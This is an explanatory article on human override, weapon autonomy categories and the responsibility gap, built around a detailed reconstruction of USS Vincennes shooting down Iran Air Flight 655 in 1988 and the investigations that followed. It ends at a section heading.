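# Human override and the responsibility gap in semi-autonomous weapons, from USS Vincennes to the present

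## Weapon autonomy, human override and the responsibility gap

Human override is a person's power to stop, refuse or reverse what an automated system does or recommends, before the harm is done. In war, the question of override arises most often in air defence, where radar, computers and missiles or guns work together to find and shoot down aircraft and missiles, sometimes within seconds. At least 89 militaries operate such systems (Bode and Watts, 2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*). As the machines have taken over more of the work, operators have moved from active control to supervision. Several times since the 1980s, these systems or their crews have fired on the wrong target. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Such accidents raise the questions of who could have stopped the shot and who should answer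 for it. Some philosophers hold that if a weapon is autonomous enough, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does, which they call a responsibility gap.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an unknown aircraft is flying towards a missile battery. The radar detects its echo, and people have no part in this beyond having set the radar up and switched it on. The computer then tracks the aircraft by joining successive echoes into a path with a speed, a height and a heading. It also assigns a track number, which lets crews, ships and batteries refer to the same object. People already affect the process at this stage, if only through what they tell each other. If two units use the same number for different objects, they will exchange correct readings but apply them to the wrong aircraft.

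The next step is identification. The computer can classify a track by how it moves, and the crew can add information that radar does not measure, such as an airline timetable, a radio call, or the knowledge that their own aircraft are returning. Hawley (2017) worked for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist on Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. His outline of a Patriot engagement in *Patriot Wars* assigns identification to people. He calls the system's algorithms "brittle" because they handle clear cases but have little capacity for ambiguous ones, which are left to the operators if they have the time and expertise. The crew must also apply the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when its forces may fire.

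Patriot's two operating modes differ in the operator's role in the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. After launch, an operator can still abort the missile as it manoeuvres towards its target.

### What IFF can and cannot show

At the identification step, crews rely heavily on IFF ("identification, friend or foe"), a name that overstates what the equipment can do. An interrogator on the ship or at the battery transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder aboard the aircraft, if it is working and switched on, sends back a code. Operators call each type of exchange a mode. Mode II replies come from military aircraft. Mode III, which air traffic controllers also use, gets replies from both civil and military aircraft. Armed forces add encrypted modes, in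 which only a transponder loaded with the current key can give a valid reply.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, since an enemy would need the key to fake it. No hostile aircraft carries a transponder that marks it as hostile, so a crew can only infer hostility. An aircraft that does not answer an encrypted challenge may be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder or yesterday's key, or an airliner, which never had a key. A Mode II reply points to a military transponder but does not show which air force it belongs to. An airliner would send a Mode III reply, but a fighter might too. How much weight a crew should give a missing encrypted reply depends on the traffic. Close to a civil air route, most of the aircraft that fail an encrypted challenge will be harmless.

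Another weakness is that a computer or an operator has to assign the reply, which arrives as a radio signal, to a track. If the assignment is wrong, the crew will read one aircraft's reply as another's, and nothing in the code itself will reveal the mistake.

### Categories of autonomy, and systems that move between them

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive governing autonomy in weapons, classifies them by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. The machine may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying potential targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and guiding the missile to its target. A target group must be a specific one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a whole class, such as every aircraft of a certain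 model.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets by itself after activation. The directive includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons in this category, where a person watches and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It does not separately define "fully autonomous", a phrase people commonly use when nobody is in a position to intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters, as arguably autonomous under the American definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. Anews reported that states have extended their talks on the subject through 2028 without deciding whether any resulting rules will bind them.

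The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows the operator to depend a good deal on the machine. An operator who picks one track from a screen has selected the target, even if the computer supplied the track, labelled it "hostile" and ranked it. The operator has made the choice, both legally and causally, but may have used little judgement in making it.

Outside the Pentagon, writers more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the image of a loop with a causal test. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process can't produce a decision without them. A person on the loop is a switch who can divert a process that otherwise runs to its end. A well-known scale of automation places "executes if the human approves" at level five and "allows a limited time for a veto" at level six, as if they differed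 only in degree. Baum and Laux rightly object that the human role changes in kind, since a weapon at level six fires if the operator freezes, while one at level five does not.

Under either vocabulary, the same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how it is operated. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can each, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for every shot. All three can also operate in modes that require a human order before firing.

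Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles at short range. Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that in automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. In manual mode it waits for an operator's command. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, connects radar, computers, displays and missiles on cruisers and destroyers. Ling, in *Accountability in Data Centric Warfare*, describes Aegis as a weapon that, once a human initiates it, targets autonomously when a specific criterion is met. But on the Vincennes, which carried Aegis, a person gave the order to fire on Flight 655.

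Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode changes it from a semi-autonomous weapon to an operator-supervised autonomous one. Hawley explains that it has an automatic mode because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in every step, but Patriot also works in the lower airspace, which is cluttered and full of tracks that are easy to misclassify. He complains that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic once it is running.

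Orders and habits can move a weapon between categories too. The makers of the Altius drone have marketed it as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but their chief executive, cited by Just Security, says an operator still makes the final call on each target. To learn who could have stopped a shot, an investigator therefore has to establish how the crew was running the system at that moment, which outsiders may be unable to do. A 2021 United Nations report described Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking without a data link to any operator. The Turkish manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously, and inspecting the drone would not show whether it did.

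### Refusing, vetoing, aborting

The operator of a semi-autonomous system can override it by withholding consent. This is mechanically the easiest override because the operator only has to do nothing, which requires neither a working button nor a quick reaction. The approaching threat creates pressure to consent, since a wrong refusal may lead to the loss of the ship and everyone on it. The operator most needs information, above all some reason to doubt the identification on the screen, and enough authority to refuse when a superior expects consent.

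In automatic mode, the operator can only veto an engagement. He has to notice that it has begun, judge it, and reach a working control before the launch. If he is distracted or hesitates, or the console fails, the weapon still fires. He also needs the authority to veto beforehand, because the weapon may fire while he is asking for it.

After launch, the only remaining override is to abort the missile in flight. This requires a live link to the missile and a way to destroy or divert it. It usually also requires new information, because the person who allowed the shot seconds earlier must now have reason to think it was a mistake. The operator must act within the missile's flight time, which may be only a few seconds at short range. With a gun such as Phalanx, the operator can order it to cease firing but cannot stop or divert rounds already in the air.

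These distinctions are less clear in practice. In 2003, after a Patriot battery had shot down a friendly aircraft, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley interprets this as a wish for a second look. In Baum and Laux's terms, the commanders had put a gate back into a process that otherwise ran by default. But the gate was in an odd place, because readying a launcher now counted as consent to fire, whether or not the person who gave the order understood it that way.

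People can also shape what a weapon does before any target appears, by limiting the area it covers or the kinds of object it may attack. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and compare it to adjusting the sensitivity of a car's emergency brake in advance. The brake acts too fast for a driver to correct it. Anticipatory control may be the only control available against a very fast threat, but it is not override in the sense used here, because it cannot save a particular aircraft that the settings failed to exclude.

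An operator needs more than a button to override a weapon system. Bode and Watts hold that the operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation outside, and be able to scrutinise the system's output instead of over-trusting it. They take it as given that the operator must also be able to abort the attack. Hawley argues that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

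Even trained crews are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not report. Long, quiet watches make it harder to stay alert. After the accidents of 2003, a US general wrote to Hawley's laboratory and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Such demands underlie the phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Under this proposed standard, people must have enough understanding of a weapon, enough time and enough power over it to be responsible for its attacks.

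### Who can answer for a wrong shot

"Responsible" has at least three senses, and arguments about accidents often switch between them. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone or anything that helped cause the event, including a captain or a faulty display. Moral responsibility is narrower and belongs to people who deserve blame. On the usual view, they must have known, or should have known, what they were doing and had some control over it. Legal responsibility depends on the body of law, and the rules differ widely. A court martial may ask whether an officer neglected his duty, while a claim between governments may end in compensation without a finding against any individual. Moral and legal responsibility overlap only partly. Criminal law in particular tends to presuppose moral responsibility, as Oimann (2023) observes in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, but a person can be morally responsible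 without being accountable to anyone, or accountable without being morally responsible.

The operator, who pressed the button or failed to press it, is the most immediate candidate for blame. Another is the commander, who gave the order, chose the mode, or sent a tired or half-trained crew on watch. A third is the designer or manufacturer, who wrote the classification rules and laid out the displays. Oimann notes that responsibility for a machine's actions has traditionally gone to either its developers or its users, and that most legal systems fault the developers when the machine performs outside the parameters they specified.

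The next party behind the manufacturer is the authority that bought the weapon, tested it and judged it fit for service. That judgement always accepts some risk, so the authority has decided in advance how often the weapon may be wrong. The Department of Defense requires its officials to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and expressly does not ask for the lowest possible risk, which a force could reach only by never firing. The last party is the state, in whose name all of them acted and which can owe reparation even when no individual was at fault.

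The same directive lists possible causes of failure, including human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, software errors, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Several of these can contribute to the same accident, so one party will seldom bear all the blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible. In Oimann's account of the argument, it would be unfair to blame people for the acts of a system they no longer control because it is highly autonomous and learns for itself. Blaming the system would also be useless, since it has no consciousness and cannot be punished. The claim concerns hard cases, in which the weapon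 does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. It excludes what she calls easy cases, such as an engineer deliberately programming a weapon to hit civilians.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, described a different failure, which she named the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator protects the system by bearing the blame for a system-wide failure over which he had little control. Elish is concerned with how people assign blame after an accident. The last person to touch the controls is easy to identify, whereas many people contribute to a poor display or a rushed training course, most of them far from the scene.

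A responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths. In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person is blamed, or one person takes blame that several should share. Impunity differs from both because someone could fairly have been held responsible, but the authorities chose not to pursue them. Impunity and a responsibility gap look alike from outside because no one is punished in either case. Telling them apart requires knowing what each person involved could see at the time, how long they had to act, and what they had the power to stop.

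## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, 3 July 1988

Iran Air Flight 655 flew every Sunday and Tuesday from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, across the Strait of Hormuz to Dubai. The trip normally took half an hour. On Sunday 3 July 1988, two missiles from USS Vincennes hit the Airbus A300 about seven minutes after takeoff.

The main source for those minutes is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second the radar and computer data and the buttons most operators pressed. It also questioned the crew, whose memories disagreed with the tapes about the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder replies. Fogarty gave all times in Greenwich time, which the US Navy marks with a Z and which was three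 and a half hours behind Iranian time.

### A gun battle beneath an air route

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers there in 1987. After an Iraqi jet hit USS Stark by mistake that May, Washington told its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. American and Iranian forces fought each other on 18 April 1988, and Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during the battle. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14, a more capable fighter, to the same airfield, which airliners also used. American intelligence then warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. The Americans thought Iran might have adapted its F-14s to attack ships, but *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, says they had no intelligence that it had.

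On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the strait. At 0615Z the Vincennes's helicopter reported that a gunboat had fired on it. Cox says the boat fired ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning. Captain Will Rogers took the Vincennes towards the boats at high speed, with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, and opened fire at 0643Z. The chase took the cruiser into Iranian territorial waters, which the rules allowed only in pursuit of an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. Cox considers the entry a breach of standing orders. He adds that Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander who approved the gunfire, did not know the ship was in Iranian waters.

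The fight was still going on when Flight 655 took off and headed towards it. At 0650Z a round jammed in the cruiser's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its rear gun, heeling over so that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew reads the sensors and directs the weapons.

### Seven minutes

The tapes and the testimony give this sequence. Distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

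| Time (Z) | What the ship's computers recorded of Flight 655 | What people did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles, 900 feet, civil transponder code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track from Iran |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft under a different track number |
| 0649 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | First radio warning, on the military distress frequency |
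| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | An operator reports a military IFF reply, and the crew starts calling the aircraft an F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | The Vincennes tells Less that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. He agrees, but orders a warning first |
| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers holds his fire |
| 0653 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet, 371 to 382 knots | Sides broadcasts the last warning on the international distress frequency. Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
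| 0654:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 0654:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 0654:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

Rogers learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time fighting the boats. At 383 knots, the aircraft would have taken roughly 75 seconds to fly from 20 nautical miles away, where he had permission to shoot, to 12 nautical miles, where he turned the key.

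If the aircraft was an F-14, as Captain Rogers believed, he could not have waited much longer to fire. The ship's missiles became less likely to hit inside ten miles, and the aircraft had reached that distance by the time the launch sequence finished, 17 seconds after he turned the key. An F-14 carrying Maverick missiles, the weapon the Americans feared, could have fired from as far away as 13 miles, so it would already have been in range.

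### Rules of engagement and warnings

The rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and firing on it, unless the captain judged that the aircraft had shown hostile intent. A supplementary order told captains that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". It also warned that the most serious danger was a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment.

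That warning meant an airliner could do little to prove itself harmless, because a disguised attacker might also fly along an airway with a civil transponder code. Fogarty, however, called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and thought ships would probably not regard an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat. Flight 655 was on a short trip and had clearance only to 14,000 feet.

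US ships broadcast warnings on two distress frequencies, one military and one international, and had instructions to use the international one for airliners. Fogarty counted five military warnings, the last from the Vincennes at 0654Z, and four international ones, the last from the Sides at 0653Z. Cox gives seven military and three international. On the international frequency, the Vincennes addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft and gave its course and speed. On the military one, after the misidentification, it addressed an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14". A nearby British ship recorded the international warnings, so they were certainly transmitted, but Fogarty judged their wording too vague for a pilot to know which aircraft the ship meant. He also thought that the airliner's pilot, who was climbing after takeoff and talking to two control centres, was probably not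 listening to the distress frequency.

The Vincennes could not easily go through air traffic control instead. American ships in the Gulf each had only one VHF radio, which they kept on the international distress frequency, and changing its pre-set channels could take an hour.

If radio calls failed, the orders called for stronger measures, beginning with locking a fire-control radar onto the aircraft. Unlike airliners, fighters usually carry a receiver that alerts the pilot to this. Sides locked on at 0648Z and got no reaction. Rogers ordered the same step at about 20 miles, but his crew had not completed the necessary button presses, and the system assigned no guidance radar to the track until after he had turned the firing key. In any case, the Vincennes's crew found the aircraft's silence threatening, but they should have expected the same silence from a busy airline crew with no warning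 receiver.

### A military reply from the airfield

At about 0650Z the identification supervisor reported that the aircraft had replied with Mode II code 1100, a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655's transponder sent only Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit, and the Vincennes's computers held no other reply for the track. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment.

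Fogarty traced the error to the supervisor's IFF display. An operator interrogates a single aircraft by setting a range gate, the window of distance from which the display accepts replies. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left the runway at Bandar Abbas, which placed his gate over the airfield, and he kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved out to sea with the airliner, but the gate stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. A reply from any transponder there would then appear to come from Flight 655.

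A ship more than 40 miles away would not normally pick up a transponder on the ground. But that morning a layer of air near the sea surface was trapping radio waves and carrying them beyond the horizon, an effect known as ducting. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 parked at Bandar Abbas. Cox thinks an F-14 is most likely, but nobody has established which aircraft it was.

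The military reply appeared once, early in the flight, and General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, noted that the crew never received it again. The tactical information coordinator, whose job included updating the air picture, interrogated the aircraft a second time and got only Mode III. By then someone had reported an "F-14" over the internal voice circuits, and another operator had given the track that label on the large screen. At least one man later remembered seeing the military code on a display that drew on the recorded data, but those data contained no such code.

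Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both reviewed the US Department of Defense report, but they differed on how much the mistaken identification of the aircraft as an F-14 mattered. Crowe did not consider it a critical error, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and he thought Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. Crist said the air-defence team was convinced from that moment that it was tracking an F-14. If Crist was right, Crowe's argument is weaker, because a crew that does not know what an aircraft is has a reason to keep checking, whereas this crew had stopped checking and was looking for confirmation.

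### The timetable and the airway

The combat information centre had schedules of commercial flights, and the identification supervisor checked his copy when the track first appeared. Ten flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. Flight 655 was the first, at 0620Z, and the next was due at 0910Z. The airliner left at 0647Z, 27 minutes late.

Fogarty did not explain why the supervisor missed it. According to Cox, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the schedule and was told there was no such flight. Cox attributes the mistake partly to the dark room, the late departure and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. The listed departure was 0950 Iranian time. Anyone who read that as Dubai time would have expected the flight at 0550Z, nearly an hour before it left. Crowe listed the delay among the reasons the aircraft looked suspicious, but half-hour delays are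 ordinary. No other departure was due for more than two hours, so a late Flight 655 was the obvious candidate.

The airliner's position added to the suspicion. It was flying a little over three miles from the centre of its airway, Amber 59, which was 20 miles wide but appeared on the large screen as a single line. Rogers had seen other airliners keep exactly to the centreline, so he took the offset as a sign that this aircraft was not an airliner. Even Crowe, who defended the decision to fire, considered the offset a peripheral point.

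### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit. The ship's radar and the altitude reports from the aircraft's transponder recorded a steady climb, and the crew of USS Sides saw it too. Yet shortly before he fired, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it approached.

The tactical information coordinator was the main source of these reports. He feared that the officers were forgetting about the aircraft during the gun battle, so he called out its range on an internal voice circuit whenever he found a gap. By the end he was shouting. Fogarty found that Rogers received correct range and altitude information until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 0653:45Z. The coordinator then began to report that its altitude was falling. The investigation concluded that about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the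 first such report and the decision to fire.

The coordinator's testimony does not fit that conclusion. He recalled no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles and said he reported the descent at 11 miles, or possibly 10, and again at nine. According to the recorded track, the aircraft reached 11 miles several seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The coordinator may have misremembered the ranges, or Rogers may have been acting on someone else's report. Three other crew members supported the claim of a descent, but Crowe could not tell whether they had done so independently.

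Later events also affected the crew's memories. Several operators recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the ship's report after the shooting said the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots. The airliner had climbed through that altitude more than two minutes before the missiles hit. It passed through it again about half a minute after the impact, as it fell into the sea. Fogarty concluded that at least one operator was remembering the fall.

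Fogarty could not work out from the tapes why the coordinator, a trained operator, reported a descent while his read-out showed a climb, and he asked the Navy for medical advice. A psychiatrist and a physiologist came to Bahrain after the hearing had closed. They attributed the error to "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was about to attack, and he would have expected an attacking aircraft to descend. Crist quoted the experts' view that under such pressure "the mind may reject incongruent data". They also thought that the coordinator saw his superior, the anti-air warfare coordinator, as weak and inexperienced, and had taken over as the leading voice on the circuit.

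Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his read-out. This explanation requires no theory of the unconscious, but it does not account for the speed of 445 knots in the ship's report.

### Track number 4474

Rogers had a different explanation. He gave it in interviews to Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Cox accepts it in his account. It depends on Link 11, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their radar pictures. Each ship has its own block of track numbers, so that two ships will not give the same number to different objects. On 3 July, by this account, the following happened:

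1. At 0647Z the Vincennes detected Flight 655 and shared it on the network as track 4474.
2. Sides detected the same aircraft and shared it as track 4131.
3. At 0648Z the Vincennes's computer worked out that the two tracks were one aircraft. It adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. No alarm told the operators about the change.
4. At 0651Z the British warship HMS Manchester joined the network and shared a friendly strike aircraft, more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman, as track 4474.
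5. When Flight 655 was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, using the number he had first heard. An operator typed the four digits into his console instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen.
6. The console displayed the other aircraft, an American A-6 bomber that was descending at about 450 knots. The operator read this out, correctly, as the answer to the captain's question.

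The tapes support the first four steps. Dotterway writes that another American ship, USS Spruance, issued the A-6's number and the Manchester passed it on, while Cox attributes the number to the computer. The last two steps rest on Rogers's account. Nobody has identified the operator, and investigators could not recover what Rogers, his adviser on air threats and his tactical action officer had on their displays.

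The tapes contain one strong piece of evidence that someone did look up the wrong aircraft. At 0652Z, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. Its speed was very close to the 445 knots in the ship's report and far above any the tapes recorded for Flight 655 before the missiles hit it. An operator who saw 11,900 feet and then looked at the airliner, at around 9,000 or 10,000 feet, would also have had the impression that the aircraft was descending. One man remembered it peaking at 12,000 feet and starting to descend at about this time, when the computers showed it at 8,400 feet and climbing.

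Dotterway tried to settle the matter with statistics. In the recorded data for Flight 655, altitude rose almost linearly as range fell, with a correlation of −0.997. Adding the single reading for track 4474 weakened the correlation to −0.293, so she concluded that the reading came from another aircraft and that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. She was right about the reading, but the range and bearing of the A-6 already showed that it came from another aircraft. The calculation cannot establish which aircraft the men on the circuit were describing.

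Fogarty rejected the idea of a track-number mix-up in two sentences, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This was correct but irrelevant, since his own timeline records two aircraft using a different number, 4474, one after the other.

Timing is a problem for this theory, however, because track 4474 vanished from the Vincennes's system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it. That was by about 0653:45Z at the latest, when the coordinator's figures started to go wrong, so his calls in the last half-minute cannot have been live readings of the A-6.

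Each of the two explanations may account for part of what happened. A wrong answer to the captain's question could have first suggested a fast, descending aircraft, and men who already expected an attack could have kept repeating that description after the number had gone. The evidence does not prove this reconstruction. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle. In his review, Crowe called the altitude error by far the most puzzling mistake and admitted that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports of a descent with the data.

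The reviewers also disagreed on whether the error decided the outcome. Crowe doubted that this information alone would have settled the issue, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist seems more likely to be right, because Rogers had already held his fire once and would have learned from an accurate report that the aircraft was still climbing, which did not fit an attack profile.

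Crowe repeated the mistakes in his first public statements, which the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft outside its air corridor, diving at more than 500 miles per hour and giving off electronic signals of an F-14. Fogarty contradicted him on every point. The aircraft's recorded speed of 383 knots is about 440 miles per hour, while the 445 knots in the ship's report is just over 510.

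### Who fired

The released version of the US Department of Defense report does not name the mode in which Aegis was running its weapons. The paragraph where the mode would belong, at the start of the section on the ship's combat doctrine, is blacked out. The recorded button presses still show that people selected Flight 655 as the target and that no missile could launch until several of them had acted.

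From about 0652Z, the missile system supervisor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the track, but the system rejected the requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not authorised them. The coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for his post, was pressing "assign" and "engage" while his console kept prompting him to select a weapon. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05Z. Three seconds later, the coordinator found the right button, "standard missile". The supervisor asked him to confirm the order aloud, and at 0654:19Z pressed "firing authorise". The first missile launched three seconds later.

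One of the automatic rules Aegis was applying labelled any track moving at 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed, as an assumed enemy. A human operator had given Flight 655 that label under the standing order about tracks from Iran. The ship's Phalanx guns played no part in the shooting, since one was out of order and the crew had set the other to hold fire. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, the crew was using Aegis as a semi-autonomous weapon.

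Aegis correctly showed the aircraft's position, speed, climb and civil transponder code. It could not recognise an Airbus, and Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Its operators could not judge an aircraft's size from the radar either. Still, Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied on the computer's information alone, he might not have fired.

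### The chances to hold fire

Rear Admiral Less could have refused permission, but he was aboard his command ship in Bahrain, and his equipment for receiving the shared radar picture was not working. He received a voice report that an F-14 was closing on the Vincennes and had no way to check it. His approval gave Rogers more authority to fire but no new information.

At 0651Z an officer in the combat information centre saw the aircraft rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and his adviser on air threats. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. Nobody else challenged the F-14 label, and the timeline records no check prompted by the remark. The officer's suggestion was correct and came with more than two and a half minutes left, but the others could treat it as one opinion against an identification that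 seemed to come from equipment.

Rogers temporarily overrode the planned engagement. His adviser asked him to fire at 20 miles, but he refused because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind a fighter might give off. The delay could have saved the airliner only if he had received better information during it, but he instead received a false report that the plane was descending.

Consoles within a few feet of Rogers showed the aircraft's correct altitude. The large screens that he and his senior officers watched could not show altitude as it changed, and he had set his own display to follow the gunboats. Each console also had a small read-out that did show changes in altitude, but Rogers habitually left the read-outs to operators who were better trained to read them. His adviser had a read-out directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft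 climbing. The adviser explained that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who were reporting.

Rogers had moved this officer, his best in air warfare, to the seat beside him for operations in the Gulf. This left the inexperienced anti-air warfare coordinator with little to do but operate a console. The adviser also spoke for the ship on the radio to Less, so he had to report on the battle while assessing the aircraft. Fogarty found that this workload made the adviser less able to judge the aircraft's identity and flight path for himself. The ship no longer had a second experienced officer checking the assessment, and no one aboard seems to have noticed.

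The remaining chance lay with USS Sides, about 18 miles away. Two of its crew recognised the track as a regular airliner, which they called the "Haj flight", and said they told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Commander David Carlson, the ship's captain, noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Fogarty listed Carlson's reasons, including how far from Sides the aircraft would pass and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The second reason suggests that Carlson had not ruled out an F-14.

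Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing, emitted no fighter radar signals and did not react when Sides locked on. Carlson assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture than he did, and he did not pass on his assessment. In those last seconds, however, at 0653Z, one of the Sides crew broadcast a warning to Flight 655 on the international distress frequency.

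## Who was held responsible for Flight 655

Fogarty sent his report up the chain of command on 28 July 1988, 25 days after the shooting. General Crist reviewed it on 5 August and Admiral Crowe on 18 August. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci approved it on 19 August and presented it to reporters that day. Each reviewer could reject the conclusions of the one below him, so the US Department of Defense report contains several judgements on the same evidence. All of them hold that Captain Rogers was right to fire, given what his crew had told him. They differ on his adviser and on how much of the blame belonged to Iran.

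### Errors without negligence

Fogarty recorded a long list of mistakes but wrote that the shooting "was not the result of any negligent or culpable conduct" by American naval personnel. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, so a crew can make many errors without being negligent. Fogarty thought Rogers had acted prudently given the time he had, the ongoing gun battle and his trust in his team, and that Rear Admiral Less had been correct to agree to the shot. His first recommendation was that the Navy take no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone.

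Fogarty's opinions were released in two copies, a longer one with passages blacked out and a shorter one. In the shorter copy, Fogarty judges Rogers by the information he used, and in the longer copy by the information "available to and used by" him. The difference matters because the aircraft's true altitude was available on consoles a few feet from Rogers, who did not use it. The longer copy also says that Rogers "reasonably believed" the aircraft to be hostile, while the shorter one says only that he believed it. A finding that the belief was reasonable would rebut a charge of negligence, but a finding that he held it would not, because a sincere belief can still be careless.

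Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that a captain has to rely on his subordinates, since nobody can double-check every report during battle. But he also wanted one of the two senior air-defence officers to confirm important reports in future, especially any that changed the captain's understanding of the situation just as he was about to fire, such as a report of descending altitude. He presented this as a lesson for later crews, but the officers of the Vincennes could have checked the altitude on 3 July by looking at a read-out they already had.

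Rogers was responsible for staffing the combat information centre. Fogarty found the watch experienced and qualified except for the anti-air warfare coordinator. Crist conceded that moving the best air-warfare officer out of that post had removed a double check. He still called the change a sound tactical decision, and wrote that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen the effect because earlier drills had gone well. This standard is generous to Rogers. He may not have been able to predict how the team would fail, but he knew he had put a less experienced man in a post that existed to catch errors.

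Carlucci told reporters that what mattered was whether the mistakes were critical and whether they came from culpability or negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quoted him answering no to both. He said that even together the errors did not seem to change the picture decisively. That is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's own opinion that Rogers might have held his fire had he relied on the computer's information alone. If so, the errors that replaced that information may well have decided the outcome.

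### The letter of censure

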